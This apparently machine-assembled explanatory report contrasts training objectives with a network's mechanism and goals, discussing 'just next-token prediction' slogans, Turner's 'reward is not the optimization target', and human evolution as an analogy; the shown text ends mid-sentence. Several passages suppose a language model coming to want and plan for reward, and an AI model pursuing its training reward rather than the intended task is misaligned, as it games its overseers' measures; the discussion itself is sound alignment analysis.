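# Training objectives, mechanisms and goals: "just predicting the next token" and "wants reward"

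## Training objectives, mechanisms and goals

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights by training rather than by hand. They start with roughly random weights, run the network on examples, measure how well it did, shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the measure, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The measure that this procedure improves is the training objective. For a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the first objective is to predict the next token of existing text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Reinforcement learning instead lets an agent, meaning a system that takes actions, try things out and adjusts it according to a numerical score called reward.

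People often describe a trained network by its training objective, and the best-known case is language models. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, collects slogans such as "glorified autocomplete" and "just next-token predictors", several of which began as narrower arguments and lost their qualifications as people repeated them. People usually draw a conclusion from the slogan. The blogger Boris the Brave, in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, complains of hearing that language models are next-token predictors and therefore cannot do some task, are not really thinking, or are only guessing. Researchers meet the same claim as an objection to their experiments. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) answers critics who hold that producing plausible continuations "is the only thing the model is doing", so no pattern in its output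 could count as a finding.

The parallel claim about reinforcement learning is that an agent trained on reward wants reward. The publisher's description of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement learning* (2020), describes the subject as one in which "an agent tries to maximize the total amount of reward it receives". The alignment researcher Alex Turner believed that trained agents pursue reward when he wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, but later argued against this belief in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

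Both claims mix up three questions that need different evidence. The first is what the developers trained the network on, which the training code shows. The second is what computation the network now carries out to turn an input into an output. This is its mechanism, and finding it requires looking inside the network and intervening on its parts. The third is what the network pursues, if anything. The evidence for that is its choices, especially in situations unlike those it trained on.

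### Predicting the next token

Training examples come from the text itself. Boris the Brave uses the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", which yields pairs such as "The" and "cat", "The cat" and "sat", and "The cat sat" and "on". The network takes in the first member of a pair and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-token vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the network assigns 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that".

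The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In the toy case, the loss is 0.81 if the text continues with "all" and 2.51 if it continues with "that". Training averages the loss over many positions in many texts. Gradient descent then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights.

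Suppose the next token is "all" and, for simplicity, that the update acts directly on the logits with a learning rate (step size) of 1. The logit of the actual token then rises by one minus its probability, and every other logit falls by its own probability.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.20 | 44.3% | 1.76 | 63.8% |
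| the | 0.90 | 32.8% | 0.57 | 19.5% |
| your | 0.10 | 14.8% | −0.05 | 10.5% |
| that | −0.50 | 8.1% | −0.58 | 6.2% |

The loss falls from 0.81 to 0.45. In a real network, the update changes the weights, and because the network uses the same weights for every text, an update from one sentence also changes its output on many others. The loss determines only which way the probabilities should move, and any internal computation that moves them that way lowers the loss.

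During this stage, called pretraining, the network always receives the real preceding tokens, whatever it predicted at earlier positions. To generate text, a program instead draws one token from the network's probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. "Next-token prediction" can therefore refer to the pretraining objective or to the way a language model produces output, one token at a time. Either meaning is easily mistaken for a claim about what happens inside the network. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* makes a small mistake of this kind when, in defending its finding against the slogan, it grants that next-token prediction "explains a mechanism, not the finding". Next-token prediction does not explain a mechanism in the sense used here, because it leaves open how the network gets from "So long and thanks for" to 44%.

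### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the network, called the policy, maps a situation to probabilities over actions. The training program samples an action, and the environment or an automated grader returns a number. Policy-gradient methods use that number, rather than a right answer supplied by text, to make the action more or less probable next time.

The simplest example has a fixed set of actions and one logit for each. Döring, Ferdinand and Klein set it as a programming task in *3. Excercise Sheet*. The chosen action's logit rises by learning rate × (reward − baseline) × (1 − the action's probability). Every other logit falls by learning rate × (reward − baseline) × its own action's probability. The exercise uses the average reward so far as the baseline. Zhang and Stone point out in their lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, that the baseline can be any number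 that does not depend on the action, so it can be zero.

A policy chooses between two actions, A and B, whose logits both start at zero. Softmax gives each a probability of 50%, which course slides from McGill University (2023) describe as the usual starting point. The policy samples A and receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1 and a baseline of zero, A's logit rises by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and B's falls by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A's probability becomes e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 73%. If the policy samples A again and receives another reward of 1, the same rule raises A's probability to about 82%.

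The reward minus the baseline scales the update. On the first step, a reward of 2 would have raised the probability of A to 88%, a reward of −1 would have cut it to 27%, and a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged. If rewards have averaged 1 so far, the baseline is 1, and a reward of 1 also changes nothing. With a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0, the rule is the same as the one behind the table above, except that the chosen action replaces the next token in the text. Pretraining and policy-gradient learning differ in how the token or action is chosen and in the size of the update, but in both the objective acts on the weights from outside the model.

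So the reward need not be an input to the network. In the worked step, the reward of 1 appears only in the training program's arithmetic, after the policy has acted. *BOW* (2025) describes a clear example in language model training. The model reads a passage and writes its reasoning about which words could plausibly follow. It never observes the word that did follow, and its only supervision is a single number that the procedure assigns once the reasoning is complete. A designer can feed past rewards to an agent as observations, but the update rule doesn't require it.

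The word "reward" obscures this, because in ordinary English a reward is something one receives and enjoys. According to de Font Reaulx's slides on reinforcement learning as a model of natural agency, theorists require reward both to provide update signals and to be what the agent tries to achieve. In the worked step, reward only provides an update signal. Turner proposes "cognition-updater" as a less suggestive name, and restricts the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods of this kind. The argument doesn't cover value iteration, for instance, which keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow from each state and uses it to choose actions. That program is explicitly written to pursue reward.

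### How a trait works and why it exists

Biologists had to separate a similar pair of questions. Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August, and listed four causes, all legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right stimuli. Its physiology readies it for migration once the hours of daylight drop below a certain level. And on that day a cold air mass passed over the area. The shortening days and the cold front, acting on the bird's physiology, are the proximate causes, which operate in the individual here and now. The lack of winter food and the genetic constitution are the ultimate causes, which shaped the response over thousands of generations of natural selection.

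Mayr thought that many heated disputes in biology arose because one side gave a proximate cause and the other an ultimate one. In his example, earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb countered that feeding tadpoles thyroid gland makes their legs grow at any time, even when they are far too young to live on land. Loeb was right about the thyroid, but this did not refute the earlier explanation, which answered a different question.

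Mayr also wrote that individuals can act purposefully but historical processes cannot, a distinction that bears on the word "wants". A bird that migrates or an animal that avoids a predator acts purposefully because it carries a program that makes it do so, while natural selection, which produced the program, has no purpose. He counted a programmed computer as an individual in this sense. On Mayr's account, then, one looks for a system's purposes in the program it runs, however that program came about.

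In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen made a finer division, into four questions about behaviour. Three came from Julian Huxley: what causes a behaviour, what its survival value is, and how it evolved. Tinbergen added a fourth, how it develops in the individual. Taborsky (2014), in a critical appraisal fifty years later, stresses that Tinbergen wanted biologists to integrate the questions as well as distinguish them. A gosling following its mother illustrates all four. The sight of her moving away makes it walk (causation). Staying near her protects it (survival value). It fixed on her soon after hatching because she was the first moving thing it could follow (development). The goose lineage inherited the capacity to fix on a mother in this way from earlier birds (evolution).

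Later writers applied these questions to machines. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which builds on an earlier proposal by Rahwan and colleagues, classes training data and architecture as development, and the incentives that shaped which kinds of model dominate AI as evolution. That is reasonable, though training resembles both development and evolution. It repeatedly modifies a single individual, as learning does, but it also builds that individual's abilities from almost nothing according to a score, as selection does. Training also depends partly on the mechanism it produces. A policy-gradient method can only reinforce actions that the policy has taken, so the network's current behavior affects how training changes it later. Still, under either heading, an account of training explains how the network came to be as it is but doesn't explain how it works.

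### What counts as a goal

The gosling example also shows how to find out what a system pursues. In the wild, the first moving thing a gosling sees is almost always its mother, so following its mother and following the first moving thing it saw usually look the same. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz separated the two by taking the mother's place when goslings hatched, and they followed him.

In this report, a system's goal is the outcome it keeps choosing when circumstances change and outcomes that used to occur together no longer do. This definition is about behaviour and doesn't require a feeling of desire, and "wants" in "wants reward" need not mean more than this. Turner's test for a reward optimiser is similar. An agent passes if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, as a person might choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the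 pleasure. On Turner's definition, an agent could pass this test without explicitly representing reward.

Another of Turner's examples shows why training alone rarely settles what an agent is pursuing. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal square, which is also the only red object around. Every update that favours getting reward then equally favours reaching the square and reaching red things. To separate these goals, an experimenter could paint the square blue, put a red box elsewhere, have the grader give reward in an empty corner, and let the agent learn about these changes. An agent pursuing the square, one pursuing red things and one pursuing reward would then head for different places, though their training records might be identical.

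An agent that wanders about in the altered room may simply be lost, in which case we learn about its abilities but little about its goal. A single choice is also weak evidence, because a goal is defined by what an agent's choices consistently track. In a follow-up, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, notes that an agent may pursue its score as a means to another aim, and that reading its written reasoning does not strictly distinguish this from valuing the score for itself. Some systems may have no goal in this sense, or may track different things in different settings.

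### The inference from objective to mechanism or goal

Both slogans are inferences from a system's training objective. People who say "it is just predicting the next token" conclude that the objective is the system's mechanism, and people who say "it wants reward" conclude that the objective is the system's goal.

Neither branch is valid as it stands, and both fail for the same reason. An objective scores outputs on the training examples, so any two networks with the same outputs there get the same score, even if they work differently inside and would behave differently elsewhere. Boris the Brave gives the example of a maths textbook. To predict "eighteen" after "Nine plus nine makes", a network could have memorised the sentence or learned to add, and the loss on that sentence would be the same. Both networks are predicting the next token, but only the one that learned to add would be any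 use on a sum it had never seen. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that looking at the learning objective, or even at the architecture and the weights, will not reveal how language models perform as they do or which capacities we may ascribe to them. To find out, they say, researchers have to alter parts of a proposed mechanism one at a time and see how the behaviour changes.

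Turner calls the step from "we select for agents on X" to "we get an agent which optimizes X" "locally invalid", and offers evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness (an organism's genetic contribution to later generations, counting its effect on relatives), yet humans do not aim at it. This shows that the step is not valid in general, but not that the conclusion is false in any particular case. Turner says that even if reinforcement learning did happen to produce reward optimisers, the selection argument would be too weak to establish it.

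The training objective still gives some information about what a network learns. A network with a low prediction loss must be good at predicting text like its training data, and training may produce some computations and goals much more easily than others. Someone could argue that a capable agent will come to want reward because reward is the easiest goal for it to learn, but that claim about training needs its own support.

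It is also a mistake to infer that a system can't plan for reward because the algorithm that trained it doesn't. A reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that a simple policy-gradient method could, with enough training, produce a network that has learned to model its situation and plan for reward within it. The reply compares this to evolution, which doesn't model or plan anything but produced people who plan how to win at Go. So someone who claims that a particular agent wants reward may be right even if their reason is bad.

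## Humans and inclusive fitness

Turner's counterexample depends on the claim that people do not aim at inclusive fitness. Researchers who study human evolution debated this claim in the 1980s and 1990s, long before it became common in arguments about neural networks. Evolutionary psychologists wanted to describe the mental mechanisms that natural selection had produced. Human behavioural ecologists measured how closely people's behaviour matched the behaviour that would leave them the most descendants, and some wrote as though people were trying to have as many descendants as possible.

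### Executing adaptations

An adaptation is a trait that evolved by natural selection because it solved a problem for an organism's ancestors. Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, and that a trait can be an adaptation without helping anyone reproduce now. If fever evolved to fight infection, for instance, people with the highest fevers may still have fewer children than people who never fell ill.

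Symons was arguing against the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who had suggested that the variety of social behaviour within a species expresses a single rule, such as "maximise the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Symons compares this to a chess program whose only rule is "win", which states the desired result but gives no way to choose a move. A mind needs mechanisms that respond to things it can detect, such as faces, tastes and threats, and Symons concludes that fitness maximising itself is "instantiated nowhere".

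Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, think people easily mistake the "goal" of natural selection for the animal's own goal because they confuse two feedback processes that both look like goal-seeking. In natural selection, designs that lead to more reproduction become more common. Inside some animals, a separate mechanism adjusts behaviour until the world matches an internal representation, as when a cold animal moves about until it is warm. Conception fixes an organism's genome, which reflects only what worked for its ancestors. If the organism behaves adaptively today, that is because today's conditions still resemble past ones in the ways that matter to its mechanisms.

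Their example is incest avoidance. Children who spend their first years in close contact tend to feel little sexual interest in each other as adults. For most of human history, the children one grew up with were usually siblings, so this mechanism prevented inbreeding. On Israeli kibbutzim, small groups of unrelated children grew up together from infancy, and they too showed little sexual interest in one another later, although they would have been suitable partners. Someone who knew only the selection pressure would predict that siblings avoid each other, but predicting the kibbutz result requires knowing that the mechanism responds to shared early childhood, not kinship.

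Tooby and Cosmides go on to argue that an all-purpose fitness maximiser is impossible in principle. Any decision rule has to rely on cues, and a cue can indicate different things in different environments. Growing up together usually indicates kinship, for example, but not on a kibbutz. Across all possible environments any cue could go with any outcome, so a rule meant to work in all of them could not use any cue. This seems right about a device that works everywhere, but it doesn't exclude a mind that represents having descendants as its goal and uses general knowledge to work out how to achieve it in its own environment. Tooby and Cosmides also argue that fitness lies so far in the future that nobody can observe it when acting, so planning has to use nearer goals that went along with fitness in the past. That is a good reason to expect selection to have produced the nearer goals, but it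 doesn't prove that such a mind is impossible, because people do plan for results they will never see.

In a 1992 chapter, the same two researchers wrote that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers". The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the phrase in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), which explains it with a screwdriver. A Phillips-head screwdriver was designed to turn screws, but it will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. The designer's intention caused the screwdriver to exist, but the screwdriver itself contains only its shape, not that intention.

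Executing adaptations is compatible with having goals, just as a chess program executes instructions and also searches for winning moves. Tooby and Cosmides agree that some of the adaptations people execute are planning mechanisms, which pursue things like a good diet or sexual satisfaction. They claim only that these mechanisms do not pursue fitness itself.

### A taste for sugar

Yudkowsky's main example is the taste for sugar and fat, which were the scarcest and most critical foods fifty thousand years ago. People who liked sweet food got more energy, and more of their children survived. After many generations everyone had the genes for the preference. This is the ultimate explanation of the taste for sugar. The proximate explanation is that certain molecules bind to receptors on the tongue, which send signals to brain circuits that make the person want to eat similar food again.

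The ultimate explanation predicts that people will have some taste of this kind, and that it will respond to foods that were valuable and scarce. It also explains why people don't much notice when their food lacks nutrients that used to be plentiful. Yudkowsky gives the example of bread, which tastes fine to us even though it lacks micronutrients that were reliably abundant in leaves and nuts. But we need the proximate explanation to predict how people will respond to a new calorie-free sweetener such as saccharin, because nothing like it played a part in the history that produced the taste. Saccharin triggers the sweetness receptors, so it will taste sweet and people will like it.

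Someone who treated the ultimate explanation as a goal would make a different prediction. We can compare three imaginary people, one who pursues fitness, one who pursues calories and one who simply likes sweet food.

| Situation | Pursues fitness | Pursues calories | Likes sweet food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe fruit when food is scarce | Eats it | Eats it | Eats it |
| Ice cream when food is plentiful and extra weight harmful | Leaves it | Eats it | Eats it |
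| Plain tea or tea with saccharin, knowing that saccharin has no calories | No preference | No preference | Chooses saccharin |

In the first situation, the ancestral one, all three do the same thing, so watching them would not tell them apart. The second separates the fitness-pursuer from the others. The entry *adaptation executors* on the online forum LessWrong adds that if taste buds maximised fitness, they would start to make lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful to someone with too many calories and too few micronutrients. The third separates the person who likes sweetness from the person who wants calories. The test has to compare tea sweetened with saccharin to plain tea. Choosing saccharin over sugar would show little, because a person who wanted descendants might also do that to stay healthy.

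Many people knowingly put saccharin in their tea. They choose it because it is sweet, but it remains open whether they want sweet things or the pleasure that sweet things give them. Experiments with dopamine and brain stimulation bear on this question.

Drugs show the same separation but do much more harm. Symons cites fieldwork by the anthropologist Robert Bailey among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco and cannabis, which had been introduced recently. Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day for enough to smoke for twelve hours. Men who smoked heavily had fewer possessions, and men with fewer possessions were less likely to marry. Tobacco and cannabis act on brain chemistry that evolved before either was available to the Efe,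 so there is no reason to expect smoking to help anyone reproduce.

### Contraception and small families

The most familiar evidence is that people with the means to raise many children have few. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, date the first fall in birth rates to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, with France about a century ahead. Much of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East followed between 1965 and 1985. In many rich countries fertility then fell again, to below the roughly two children per woman needed to keep a population stable. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe how a 1986 paper by Daniel Vining challenged evolutionary accounts of modern behaviour by observing that high status no longer led families to have more children.

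Symons observes that most people consciously choose to have far fewer children than they know they could have. They know this because some couples of ordinary means have very large families. These choices are more direct evidence of what people want than low fertility, which alone would not show it, since people can aim at something and fail to get it. Tooby and Cosmides mention the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose families average more than ten children. Hardly anyone outside the community has shown interest in copying "the few simple steps" that lead to this result.

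Some researchers have replied that small families may be the better strategy. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that maximising reproductive success is not the same as maximising births, because an animal that bred as fast as possible could not rear its young. Kaplan and colleagues report that many birds adjust the size of their clutches to conditions in ways that tend to maximise the number of surviving young. The evidence for this trade-off between bearing and rearing young is less consistent in people. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* finds evidence of it in church registers covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival*, Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson (2012) describe the literature as mixed on whether extra births make existing children more likely to die.

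A modern couple might then have two children, educate them well and end up with more great-grandchildren than the neighbours who had seven. But for the couple to have even as many grandchildren as the neighbours, each of the two would need to have three and a half times as many children as each of the seven, unless many of the seven died young, and few children die young in rich countries.

In 1995, Kaplan and colleagues studied 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether small families produce the most grandchildren. Men with fewer children had better-educated and better-paid children, but they did not have the most grandchildren. Kaplan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that modern fertility does not maximise fitness.

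Wealth might take more than two generations to lead to more descendants, so the best test follows families for longer. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, studied 13,672 babies born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, using national registers to find every descendant born by the end of 2009. The babies' parents had 3.2 children on average, and the babies later had 1.7.

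Goodman and colleagues measured long-term fitness by estimating future births, because the youngest generations of a family had not finished having children. They estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, based on age, sex and number of children so far. They multiplied each estimate by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from the original baby, which is a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and an eighth for a great-grandchild, and added up the results. For example, someone with two living grandchildren, each expected to have one more child, and four living great-grandchildren, each expected to have two, would score 2 × 0.25 × 1 + 4 × 0.125 × 2, or 1.5.

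The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) compared children from families with one or two children to those from families with seven or more. Those from the smaller families had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher and incomes a fifth of a standard deviation higher, and they were considerably more likely to go to university. These advantages weakened with each generation but mostly persisted among grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and they were largest in families that were already well off. But the descendants of small families did not reproduce more. The number of children a person had strongly predicted long-term fitness, and people who had few children had fewer long-term descendants in total.

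The study is observational, and even poor families in Sweden can expect their children to survive, so the result might differ in a harsher place. Still, the study tested the most plausible explanation of how small families could maximise fitness, over about as many generations as anyone has records for, and found that the explanation failed.

Kaplan and colleagues instead offer a proximate explanation. Among hunter-gatherers wealth was mostly food, and how long a mother breastfed and how well she ate affected how soon she could conceive again. Extra resources therefore led to extra children without anyone planning it. Land and money don't affect ovulation this way. Parents still respond to opportunities for their children to learn valuable skills, and schooling raises earnings so much in modern economies that parents keep investing more in each child and have fewer. On this account, people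 with two children and a large university fund are doing what their psychology evolved to do, in conditions where it no longer leads to the most descendants.

### Behaviour that does track fitness

The behavioural ecologists also had evidence. Goodman and colleagues note that richer men have had more children across a range of pre-industrial societies, and that family sizes in some of these societies come close to the number that would maximise fitness given what parents can provide. Industrial societies can also be less anomalous than they look. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* (Stulp, Sear and Barrett, 2016) describes a study of Mongolia in which people in the wealthier cities had fewer children than people in the poorer countryside. Within each area, however, people with more resources had more children, a pattern that a national average would have hidden.

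Stulp and colleagues also complain that evolutionary psychologists tend to assume a mismatch between modern life and ancestral conditions and seldom measure it. When a mechanism is exposed to novel cues, the result is maladaptive only if people have fewer descendants than before, and the only way to find out is to count descendants.

Symons doubted that counting people's children tells us about their minds. People who step out of the way of oncoming trucks presumably have more children than people who don't, but that doesn't show how they see trucks or decide to move. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than men of the same age who had not. Symons thought this finding was compatible with nearly any psychology, including one with no adaptations for killing.

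Both positions are sound because they concern different questions. When behaviour matches what would maximise fitness, many different goals could explain it, just as many goals could explain eating ripe fruit in a famine. Cases where behaviour diverges from fitness rule out some of those goals, but finding out how often it diverges requires measuring fitness, as Stulp and colleagues say. There is much less disagreement than the heated debate suggests about whether people have a general mechanism for maximising fitness. Stulp and colleagues reject the idea and report that most other behavioural ecologists do too.

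One could argue that selection did quite well, since people mostly want food, sex, status and children, which are close to what fitness requires. Some people who have too few children to replace themselves also wanted more. Kaplan and colleagues attribute part of the fall in fertility below replacement to educated people who delay having children and then find that they cannot have as many as they planned. But people also pursue these aims in ways that don't serve fitness. They use contraception to have sex without having children, and some adopt unrelated children, which doesn't pass on their genes. A person who cared about sex and children only as means to passing on genes would have little reason to do either.

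Human population growth is another argument for the success of selection. Tooby and Cosmides accept that the population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, and that people on average have therefore behaved very adaptively, in the sense of leaving descendants. They reply that better food production and public health account for most or all of the growth, and that a few mechanisms working extremely well could hide many that misfire. Also, if generations last 25 years, a thousandfold increase spread evenly over 400 generations requires only about 2.03 surviving children per couple. People who cared about food, sex and their children's welfare could easily manage that without ever thinking about their genes.

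### The limits of the parallel

The human case shows that a process can select for X over an enormous number of rounds and produce a capable system that does not aim at X. It also counts against inferring a mechanism from an objective, and the blogger Scott Alexander uses it this way in the argument over next-token prediction.

The human example doesn't establish how often a system's goals differ from the objective that shaped it, because humans are a single case, or perhaps one of many products of a single process. It also doesn't show that a selected system never aims at what it was selected for. Selection produced animals that can plan, and a person who has read some genetics could decide to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. The example is a guide to what training will do to a network only to the extent that training resembles natural selection in the respects that matter,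 and in several it doesn't.

Selection acts on genes, and genes do not specify what a person knows or plans. The human genome contains roughly three billion base pairs, or about 750 megabytes, which is far too little to list the hundred trillion or so connections in a brain. Selection could shape the body, some drives and the machinery of learning, and each person's brain then worked out the rest. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of hunger, which evolution instilled, while the hungry person had to figure out how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. If that person's plans reduce their fitness, selection can only make some genes rarer in later generations, not change the plans themselves.

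Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the weights that produce the behaviour. If a network adopts a plan that loses reward during training, the next updates make that plan less likely. The difference is one of degree, since a trained language model can also use new information in its context without any change to its weights.

Selection also acts on very little information. A lifetime of choices is reduced to a number of surviving offspring, which depends heavily on luck. Pretraining supplies a separate loss for every token and a direction of change for every weight, whereas evolution depends on random mutations. Training should therefore fit a network to its objective much more closely than selection fitted people to theirs, at least in the kinds of situation that occur in training. But different motives could still fit those situations equally well, as in the sugar table, where three motives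 produced identical behaviour as long as food was scarce.

Sweeteners and contraceptives spread within a few generations, much too fast for natural selection to adapt people to them. Developers, by contrast, can put a network into a new situation and train it there the same week. But they have to think of the situation first, and a deployed model will encounter some they did not anticipate.

A language model also has knowledge that our ancestors lacked. No one in the Pleistocene had the idea of a gene, so no one had a concept of inclusive fitness that selection could turn into a desire. A model trained on much of the internet will have encountered explanations of reward, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. One obstacle that may have kept people from wanting fitness is therefore missing, so someone could accept everything that Symons, Tooby and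 Cosmides say about people and still expect such a model to learn to want reward.

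## The view that a language model only predicts the next token

The human case shows that we can't tell how a system works just from knowing what shaped it. But the best-known defenders of the view that language models only predict the next token start from what a finished model does when someone runs it, rather than arguing from training alone.

### Shanahan's engineering fact

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London set out a careful version of the view in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024). Shanahan distinguishes the "bare-bones" language model from the chatbot that people talk to. The bare-bones model only turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one, while the chatbot adds a program that samples tokens and manages the turns of the conversation.

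When someone enters "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a model returns "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan says the user has, in an important sense, asked which words are most likely to follow those words in the public body of English text. Rating "Burundi" as likely after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" doesn't mean the model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, just as rating "little" as likely after "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowledge of any fact. Shanahan compares the model to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge but has no beliefs.

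An obvious objection is that models solve reasoning problems that were not in their training data, so they must be doing more than "just" predicting tokens. Shanahan replies that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does", and finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve such problems, if unreliably. Critics quote the "engineering fact" line as if it were a dismissal. Shanahan also denies that models cut and paste fragments of their training text. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects the conclusion that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. Shanahan also regrets writing in the article that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and now prefers "cast as".

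The weakest step in Shanahan's article is the claim that a bare-bones model's internal mechanisms, "whatever they are", cannot be sensitive to whether the words it predicts are true. This is right if it means that the model cannot check whether they are true, but doubtful if it means that nothing inside the model varies with truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that earlier researchers found information in a model's internal activity about whether its statements are accurate. Shanahan could answer that such a correlation falls short of belief, but that answer concerns the meaning of "belief" rather than what the network computes.

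### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of the harms and costs of ever larger language models. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data, according to how those words tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, while the training data contain only forms. They add that human speakers intend to communicate something and keep track of what their listeners know, while a model does neither, so any coherence in its output comes from the reader.

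That is a claim about meaning, and it does not depend on predicting one token at a time. If a model trained on the same text produced whole paragraphs at once, the argument would still apply. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) also separates prediction from parroting. Parrots copy sounds and do not predict words, and a system that predicts words might, at least in principle, use their meanings. Shanahan accepts the engineering claim but not the parrot claim. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) says that current models are "surely more than" stochastic parrots.

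Bender and colleagues also say that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". This is partly a claim about what is inside the network, and they support it mainly by pointing to what the training data lacked. They also cite experiments in which systems of the time lost their apparent understanding when researchers removed accidental cues from the tests, which is evidence about those systems. The argument from training data infers a mechanism from training, and the same inference fails for people and sugar.

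Popular versions of this view combine a claim about a model's output with a claim about whether it thinks. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) quotes Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models write by making statistically informed guesses about the next word and "not by thinking". Guessing the next word describes the output, and the claim that models don't think would need separate evidence. Lin says more carefully that each call to a model consists of next-token prediction, even when the model controls tools in a loop, but that this doesn't fully describe what the whole system can do.

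### Four readings of "just predicting"

The sentence "it just predicts the next token" can be a claim about any of four things.

| Claim about | Evidence it needs | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining task | The training code, or the developers' description of it | True |
| The output format | The program that runs the model | True of the standard design |
| The internal mechanism | Experiments on the computations inside the network | Too vague to test until someone says which computation is meant |
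| A ceiling on ability | A proof that no such network can do a task, or a failure that survives better prompts, larger models and further training | Does not follow from the task or the output format |

Producing text one word at a time is less restrictive than it sounds. The probability of any text equals the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. A set of next-word probabilities can therefore exactly describe the output of any system that writes text, whatever its method. Kalai and colleagues make this point, saying that, statistically, the autocomplete view matters no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time.

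The next-token format also does not confine a model to common words. The Argument's columnist points out that a chatbot will write improbable text on request, and asks how a machine that predicts the likeliest next token could do that. It can because improbable words become probable after a request for them. The example refutes the idea that models always produce bland text, but not the claim that their output takes the form of next-token predictions.

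A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the previous two, which limits its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should end in "her mind" and "his mind". The last two words are the same in both, so the model cannot tell them apart and must be wrong at least half the time. This limit comes from how little text the model can see, not from predicting the next word, which modern language models also do.

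Failures of a particular model are much weaker evidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and reaches the right answer, one. Both models write one token at a time, so this does not explain DeepSeek-V3's errors.

### Likely and unlikely answers

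The best support for taking the training objective seriously is that it affects a model's behaviour. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted these effects before testing for them. (Autoregression here means predicting each word from the words before it.) They reasoned that a network trained to predict internet text would do better on tasks that are common in that text, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer and likelihood is irrelevant.

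To see why likelihood should leak in, consider a simple cipher. The code rot-13 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further on in the alphabet, and people use it online to hide spoilers. By Bayes' rule, the best guess at the original message is the one that maximises

P(coded text | message) × P(message).

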